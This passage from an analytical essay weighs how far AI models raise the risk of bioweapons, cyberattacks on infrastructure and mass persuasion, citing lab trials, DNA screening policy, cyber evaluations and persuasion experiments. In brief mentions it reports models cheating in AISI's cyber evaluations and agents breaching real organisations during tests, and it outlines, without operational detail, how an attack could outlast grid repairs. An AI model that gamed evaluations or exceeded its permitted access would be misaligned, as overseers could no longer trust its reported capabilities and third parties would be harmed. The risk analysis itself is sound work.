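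The trial also shows that multiplying average success rates can underestimate overall success. For the internet group, 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 is about 1%, yet 6.6% completed all three tasks. One reason is that participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the 12% already includes that step. Another is that the same people tended to do well at all the tasks. Only about nine members of the internet group produced the virus, but five of them also assembled the DNA, a much higher rate than the 18% for the whole group.

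### Reading the two results together

The obvious interpretation is that AI gave novices knowledge but not practical laboratory skill. Mid-2025 models made novices about three and a half times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but models of the same generation made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. Scale AI cautioned that its study was entirely digital and that people would still have to apply the knowledge in the physical world.

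Part of this contrast comes from how the two teams measured success. A correct answer counts immediately in the computer study, whereas participants who completed only two of the three core tasks get no credit in the main laboratory result. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, usually by a modest margin. But the upper end of their interval for the core sequence is 2.35, well below the improvement in the computer study, so some of the contrast is probably real.

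Of the individual tasks, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, even though this depends on tacit knowledge such as sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells look healthy. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, and the AI group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner. More than half of the internet group also managed it, which surprised the organisers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so it seems novices can learn at least some tacit skills by watching other people.

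AI made no visible difference to the final success rate in assembling DNA. Much of that task was thinking, because participants had to compare genetic sequences and choose the right parts before starting the manual work. If AI helped with knowledge and failed only with manual work, it should have helped here.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation looked for the reason by checking the participants' conversations with the AI models against their laboratory notebooks.

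In the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested materials for assembling DNA, and 56 of them had apparently asked for the right parts, but only 12 succeeded. On those figures, nearly all the failures happened during the lab work, and tacit knowledge looked like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested a selection of parts that included the right ones along with others. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 had used the wrong parts and four had used the right parts with an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, including the 12 who did.

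So the success rate at the manual step may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the first count implied. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made mistakes before the point where manual skill could have helped. The AI had given incorrect advice in many of the conversations. Hong and colleagues had already found, similarly, that people with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group, but those requests were no more likely to be correct.

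If all 60 had used the right parts and method and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who recognised good advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that some of the others might have failed anyway. Even with better advice on this task, participants would still have had to produce the virus, and only 18% of the AI group succeeded at that.

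A better chatbot would help little if poor lab technique caused most of the failures, but it could raise success rates if wrong advice caused many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is a reasonable inference from old transcripts, but confirming it would take a new trial, because novices can still misunderstand correct advice.

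The trial's 5 to 7% also does not measure a novice's chance of succeeding with a weapon. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials, join the steps and hide the project, all of which makes success less likely. But the participants had only about 156 hours, and a determined person could take years. Participants also varied widely in how they used the AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed it a photograph of their work. METR's author says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory, and proposes running them about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, roughly what developers spend on a leading written test of biological knowledge.

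Repeated trials would be useful partly because forecasters have begun to link their risk estimates to the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Robotic laboratories and designed genomes

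A robotic laboratory takes over some of the manual work that better advice leaves to people. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the model GPT-5 planned tests and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply, using cell machinery outside living cells. GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. Over more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein fell by about 40%.

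The experiment matters for this route because no person had to pipette those reactions and the model could learn from many failed tests. If such laboratories become common, some of the tacit knowledge needed in the execution stage will be built into machines that anyone with an account can use. But the task, mixing small volumes of liquid and measuring the result, suited robots unusually well, and people still prepared the materials and loaded the machines. Work with living cells over several weeks includes more steps where someone has to notice that something looks wrong.

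A robotic laboratory also adds a gatekeeper, because Ginkgo can see what its customers ask it to make and can refuse. In the chain formula, an attacker who uses such a service replaces a physical step that requires skilled hands and has a low chance of success with one that depends on deceiving an informed supplier. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how carefully the supplier checks. An attacker who owned the robots would face no such check, but buying and maintaining robots takes money and some of the same technical skill, so this option is mostly open to states and well-funded groups.

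AI has also made progress at the design stage. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genetic sequences to compose complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and these killed their targets in the laboratory. This weakens the claim that designing a working virus always requires copying a natural one.

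Designing working bacteriophages with AI is still far from designing a pandemic. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and their genomes are among the smallest and best understood in biology. Even so, experts had to build and test about 300 of the AI's designs to find the sixteen that worked. Someone without a laboratory would have no way to run those tests. The gap would narrow most if design tools and robotic laboratories improved together, because robots could then do the testing.

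### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Defenders can also make the execution stage harder. Most biologists who need a stretch of DNA order it from a company, which can check the order. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the usual procedure. The supplier compares the order with the known sequences of pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

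Gammack runs such a company and wants the government to make screening compulsory. He has an obvious commercial interest in this, since careful suppliers bear costs and delays that careless ones avoid. But his argument is good. A buyer can go to whichever supplier checks least, so the protection depends far more on the least careful supplier than on the average one.

A 2024 framework made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of US federal research funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the government's health preparedness office. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, summarises the replacement in *New U.S. DNA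 screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The old framework already included much of this, but suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The larger change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test both the suppliers and their screening software. A researcher who violates the policy can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse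 any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A company that sells to both federal grantees and private buyers may screen everyone, but it doesn't have to, and one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes scientists who mostly welcome the policy but point out its limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says it will make misuse harder but regrets that it reaches only federal grantees. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only in the United States, that it leaves out synthesizers already in use, and that biologists have other ways to alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts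 that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Congress could close the main gap, and there is unusual agreement that it should. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA. Bipartisan bills are before the House and the Senate, though neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants the final version to cover every supplier and to have NIST test screening software against sequences designed by AI. Such tests matter because, as Gammack also mentions, software that looks for resemblance to known threats will become less reliable as AI produces sequences unlike any in nature.

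American rules are harder to apply to foreign suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that these rules could spread through trade, because suppliers anywhere would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Trade would have little effect on suppliers that don't want American customers, but it might make such suppliers rarer.

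An invented example shows why screening is valuable even if AI keeps improving. Suppose that an attacker who has the materials would succeed 30% of the time, and that screening cuts the chance of getting them from 90% to 30%. The overall chance of success then falls from 27% to 9%. If better AI advice doubles the success rate of attackers who have the materials to 60%, the overall chance rises to 18%, still below the original 27%. Even perfect advice on every other step couldn't raise it above 30% unless the attacker found another source of materials or a different plan. The novice trials didn't test whether participants could get the materials, because the organisers supplied them.

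Screening works only at the execution stage, and 王 reports that Gronvall would also put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those would help at the persistence stage and against natural pandemics. The United Kingdom is trying to address several stages through its AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Hindustan Times describes as the first in the world. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It is too new to have results. The first aim may turn out to be more valuable, because a vaccine that arrives months earlier reduces *R* regardless of who made the pathogen or how they got past the other checks.

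### Skilled teams and Anthropic's two thresholds

The novice trials are weak evidence about a group like Aum, which had trained scientists, or about a state. A team that can already do the manual work may need help with only one or two difficult steps, and good advice on those could raise its chance of success much more than it would a beginner's. Skilled users are also better at spotting the wrong answers that misled novices in the laboratory trial. METR's author thinks trials with experts are essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work could be dangerous.

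For now, the main public judgements about such teams come from the developers. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

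The two statements are compatible because a model can save a capable team months of work without replacing the specialist the team can't recruit. In the terms used here, such a model would give a well-funded group substantial uplift while remaining below CB-2. Whether the group would have a 50% chance of causing a pandemic also depends on its laboratory, its materials and how the pathogen behaves outside the laboratory.

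Anthropic's precautions suggest that it takes seriously the CB-1 concern that a model could help less skilled people. According to the Hindustan Times, the company launched Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, and in August it reduced these false alarms by about 85%. It said at the time that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The filters are consistent with Anthropic treating the model as though it had reached CB-1, but a company can adopt such precautions before anyone has shown that a novice would succeed.

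Filters help only if users can't easily get around them. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI in the computer study gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Those were mid-2025 models, and developers have since strengthened their protections. A safeguard may also stop most novices even if it fails against a determined expert.

### Mirror bacteria

One variant of this route, creating mirror bacteria, requires much greater capability. Proteins, DNA and many other molecules of life occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

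If the scientists are right, a mirror bacterium would be dangerous mostly because it could persist in soil and water and keep infecting new hosts from there, so isolating patients would not end the outbreak. But nobody can make one today. The scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances, which puts it out of reach of a novice or a group like Aum. AI that sped up biological research could shorten that time, most likely for well-equipped laboratories. Governments and funders have a chance to stop the work early because it would first need several advances in basic science. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe.

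## Cyberattacks on infrastructure

A cyberattack that blacks out a city is a series of commands, with nothing to grow, build or transport. An AI that can work out the commands can usually send them too, so the gap between planning an attack and carrying it out is smaller here than on any other route. Persuasion also happens through software, but it requires a person's cooperation, whereas a badly protected computer executes commands from anyone who has the right access.

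The difference in required capability appears later, when the attacker has to make the damage last. The power stations, cables and engineers usually survive a cyberattack, and the engineers start looking for the fault within minutes. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker must either do damage faster than the engineers can repair it or destroy things they can't easily replace.

Utilities and factories run two kinds of network. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) reads sensors and controls valves, switches and pumps. Attackers usually enter through the IT network. To damage the plant, they normally have to get from there to the OT network and know how to misuse the equipment it controls.

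### Thirty-two steps through a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

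AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3.

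Because each result comes from only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for April and from 26% to 88% for May, so luck could explain much of the difference. But a small real improvement at each step could also double the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

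Attackers can also retry cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the price of a full-length run at about $85 with two earlier Claude models. If each run succeeds 30% of the time and the runs are independent, two runs give a 51% chance of at least one success. So on this one task, even the April version was at about the 50% line for anyone willing to pay for two runs.

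A real company might notice the first attempt, though. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. RAND's researchers saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had made earlier, so a failed attack may leave the next attacker closer to success if nobody cleans up properly.

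The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation. Scores like these call for some caution, because AISI announced in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In 2026 AI agents also breached real organisations during tests, and OpenAI acknowledged that agents running one cyber evaluation had done so.

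### Doubling times

AISI also measures progress with a larger set of shorter tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year.

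Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump, and its tasks are no longer well suited to finding out. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and both models solved nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much text each model may process per task. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

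Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data on software tasks that the doubling time has been 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The trend is therefore probably not an accident of one set of tasks. These estimates cannot be used to predict when an attack on a power grid would be likely to work, because nobody has measured how many expert-hours such an attack takes against active defenders.

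### Getting from the office to the plant

AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", is closer to an attack on infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can get from an office network to a plant's controls without human help, although the network was simulated and nobody was defending it.

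*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested language models in simulated digital substations, the sites where a power grid changes voltage and switches lines. The models had trouble manipulating live systems, which requires tracking how the equipment's state changes. Tools designed for the domain reduced this difficulty considerably, so part of the obstacle was a lack of suitable software, which an attacker could also write or obtain.

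In a laboratory experiment reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller so that it worked on another device. Forescout concluded that AI could lower the barrier for attackers, but that significant hurdles remained before an AI could do this without human guidance.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker stole data from nine Mexican government bodies, using commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work. One victim was the water utility in Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the attacker used AI there to identify and target the control systems. Finding control systems is still far from using them to cause damage, but finding them used to require someone who could recognise industrial equipment.

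Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that many people want to destroy a plant, and that attacks have stayed rare because learning how to do it takes years in the industry. One example is malware whose author finished the part that spreads between machines but never wrote the part that opens a valve.

This is probably right about the past, but the barrier is less reassuring than the one in biology. Much of what a plant engineer knows is written down in manuals, wiring diagrams and operating procedures, often on the office network that the attacker has just entered. An AI can read all of it in an afternoon. But it can't easily get practice. An attacker who has never tried the commands on the same equipment doesn't know whether they will damage it or trigger a safety shutdown. A well-funded state can buy the equipment to find out.

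### What OpenAI's Critical level claims

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can qualify for that level by independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems (those built or configured to resist attack), or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

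The strongest evidence comes from expert-supervised tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, but no ideas or directions. After 29 hours it had taken control of a computer through a widely used browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

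The security company Irregular obtained less dramatic results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest and had no success against fully hardened targets. Its score for evading detection barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Evading detection matters for attacks on infrastructure because an attacker who wants to strike many sites at once has to stay hidden in all of them until the attack.

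The two sets of results can both be right. OpenAI let Astra run for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents, and a longer or better-equipped attempt may succeed where a shorter one fails. But one browser and one operating system are not "many" hardened critical systems. The designation looks like a cautious judgement from strong but limited evidence, which is reasonable when a company has to decide how carefully to guard a model.

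The cyber tests in OpenAI's system card for Astra provide little evidence about physical damage. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include the disruption of industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions. But the tests mostly cover browsers, operating systems, databases and other ordinary software, and they measure whether Astra can break in. To cause a catastrophe at an industrial plant, an attacker would also need to know what to do once inside its systems, and the damage would have to persist despite repair efforts.

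### The damage so far

Cyberattacks have caused physical damage or power cuts several times. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that investigators found in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It is thought to have ruined about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide but did almost no harm elsewhere, because its designers had written the destructive code for the exact arrangement of machines at Natanz. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium.

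Two cyberattacks, both widely blamed on Russia, cut off power in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015 attackers who had been inside three electricity companies for months opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Technicians drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. On 17 December 2016 an attack on a single large substation blacked out about a fifth of Kyiv for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that the second attack was also meant to damage equipment. He thought the attackers had tried to disable protective devices so that the operators would cause the damage themselves as they restored power, but that this failed because of mistakes in the attackers' program.

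NotPetya caused far more economic damage, and creating it required no knowledge of industrial plant. In June 2017 its creators, whom several governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies worldwide and made their computers unusable. The White House estimated the cost at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said staff had kept about 80% of the normal volume moving by hand during that time.

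The attackers in all these cases probably worked for states. In Ukraine in 2015 and at Maersk in 2017, people limited the harm by doing their computers' work by hand. The attacks on physical equipment affected only a few sites. NotPetya is the more worrying precedent for the $100 billion outcome, because attackers who target software shared by thousands of companies don't need a separate plan for each one. In July 2024, an accidental fault in an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, and technicians had to repair many of them in person. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour and told its customers how to fix the problem, neither of which an attacker would have done.

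A single attack ten times as costly as NotPetya is plausible, and AI makes it more plausible by helping attackers find flaws in common software. Such an attack would have to hit more companies than NotPetya did, disrupt them for longer, or disable a service that many others depend on, such as payments or electricity.

### What it would take to kill millions

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which attackers hide malicious software in the control rooms of power stations in the northeastern United States. On a day the attackers choose, the software damages 50 generators and cuts off electricity to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C. Some areas get power back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks. *Business Blackout* estimates the cost to the American economy at $243 billion,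 rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. It describes the scenario as improbable but technologically possible.

Even the mildest version of the blackout scenario costs well over $100 billion, though no version comes near ten million deaths. People die as hospitals, water supplies and traffic signals fail, but outside help arrives and the power returns, so mass death would require much more than a large blackout.

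Puerto Rico gives a rough idea of how many people a long blackout could kill. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to the whole island in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, or 0.09% of the population of about 3.3 million. The same proportion of Americans would be about 300,000 deaths, which is about a thirtieth of ten million.

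This comparison could overstate or understate the deaths from a cyberattack. The hurricane itself killed some of those people and damaged roads and houses, which a cyberattack would not do. But ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators from a mainland that still had power. If a whole continent lost power, there might be no such help, and deaths could rise much faster than the number of people affected.

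The highest estimates of deaths assume that nobody repairs the damage. William Graham chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that could damage electronics across the country. At a congressional hearing in 2008, he agreed that nine in ten Americans might die within a year of a severe attack. He reasoned that a basically rural economy without modern infrastructure could support perhaps 30 million people. That figure estimates how many people the land could feed without repairs, and it leaves out imports, rationing and the efforts of several hundred million people to restore power. These omissions make it an implausible forecast for a cyberattack.

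An attacker would need to overcome repairs in at least one of three ways:

- Many regions would have to go down at the same time and stay down, so that none could help the others.
- The attack would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace.
- The outage would have to stop the supply of water or food for longer than stocks and improvised replacements could last.

The first is difficult because each site needs its own preparation. If an attacker has to hide in 50 power companies until the chosen day, and each company has a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion before then, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A single discovery could lead the other 49 to search their systems. AI could shorten the preparation, since thousands of copies can study thousands of sites at once, and a shorter wait leaves less time for discovery. This is probably the largest contribution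 more intelligence could make to a mass-casualty attack.

A cyberattack can in principle destroy equipment. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator within minutes using only commands sent to its controls. A grid's most important machines are its largest transformers, many of which weigh more than 100 tonnes. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and buyers now often wait two years or more. If an attack destroyed hundreds at once, replacing them would exceed the world's spare manufacturing capacity. But no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer, and these transformers have protective devices, including mechanical ones that no remote command can switch off.

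A lack of water would probably become dangerous first. Most cities need electricity to pump and treat water, and people can survive only a few days without drinking. Many waterworks have generators, however, and the army can bring water by lorry to one city much more easily than to a hundred. Food would take longer to run out but would be harder to replace. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled harvests after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which they say cyberattacks could cause. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields of the main crops fell by 15 to 37%. Once those stocks ran out, the fall was 35 to 48%. Losses like these could kill very large numbers of people, but only if people failed for more than a year to restart enough of the world's industry.

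To kill tens of millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to prevent repairs for months across a continent or more. Even that would fall well short of extinction, because it would not directly harm people who grow their own food and draw their own water. An attacker could prolong the outage by attacking again after each repair, but operators who knew this was happening could disconnect the affected computers and run what they could by hand.

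### Whether AI patches as fast as it attacks

System owners can use the same AI capability that attackers use to find flaws. In July 2026 AISI described using several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, and all of them found something worth fixing. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it would have without Claude, which lets defenders test more of their plant.

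Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own source code and network plans, which attackers usually have to steal or guess. When defenders find a flaw first, they can release a patch that protects everyone who installs it from later attacks using that flaw. AI can both find flaws and write patches. At the final of a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software and patched 61%. Those systems used much weaker models than today's.

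Developers can also give defenders better access than attackers. OpenAI offers vetted users Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra with fewer restrictions. It completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary version. But this advantage lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing of the open models, and one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost about $1.19 for a full-length run. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos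 Preview's jump in capability.

Half a year is plenty of time to update phones and browsers, which usually install updates automatically within days, but industrial equipment often takes longer. Controllers often stay in service for 20 years or more, and some come from manufacturers that no longer exist. Installing an update may mean stopping a plant that runs day and night, and a faulty update could cause an accident, so operators wait for planned maintenance. If a plant can update its controllers only once every 18 months, and attackers obtain today's best AI capabilities within six months, the plant may be exposed for a year.

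AI also makes a published patch more dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed it, because it can help attackers study the patch to work out the flaw. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 known flaws in part of a browser, giving it the patch for each, and it got full marks. OpenAI thinks the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated that score. Delays in installing patches were already harmful before AI could do this. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, although it could also infect up-to-date machines by stealing passwords.

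AI will probably help defenders at least as much as attackers in software that updates quickly, but help attackers more in old industrial systems, at least for several years. Old equipment can make recovery easier, however. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, technicians restored power within hours partly because they still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover. Utilities can limit the damage from an attack by training staff to work without the control room, separating plant networks from office networks, and keeping spare transformers. These measures cost money even in years without an attack, but they help whether or not defenders have found the flaw that attackers use.

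## Mass persuasion

An AI that persuades people needs no machines of its own, because the people it persuades can act for it, using the keys, passwords, votes and sometimes weapons they already have. But most people who change their minds do nothing about it. Someone newly convinced that the government should spend more on defence may mention it to friends and perhaps vote differently three years later. On this route, the cognition-to-action gap is the gap between changing people's answers on a questionnaire and getting many of them to act together for long enough to matter.

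The route has three versions, which differ in how many people the AI must convince and how much it must ask of them:

- Mass shift: AI systems move the opinions of millions of people slightly, for instance to swing an election or start a panic.
- Targeted persuasion: an AI wins over a few people with power or access, such as a military commander or an engineer at an AI company.
- Dependence: an AI becomes the adviser that ministries, companies or armies follow as a matter of course, and its advice steers them.

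Shifting mass opinion takes only moderate skill in each conversation but requires an enormous audience. Targeted persuasion takes much more skill, because the AI must get a particular person to do something risky. Making people dependent on an AI's advice takes hardly any rhetorical skill, but the advice has to be good enough for long enough that they stop checking it. Nearly all the experiments so far are relevant to shifts in mass opinion.

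### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test. In three of its four experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a policy position, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

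| Persuader | Shift towards the position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual debater or layperson had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

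The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

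An advantage that depends on saying more may not carry over to a phone call or a meeting, where nobody can deliver 300 words at once. It may also shrink with a busy official who stops reading after two lines.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, although they presumably learned to canvass by talking to people.

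In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

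### The large experiments of 2025

Two earlier projects tested AI political persuasion at larger scale or in real elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the best performers, moved opinion by almost 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36 and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

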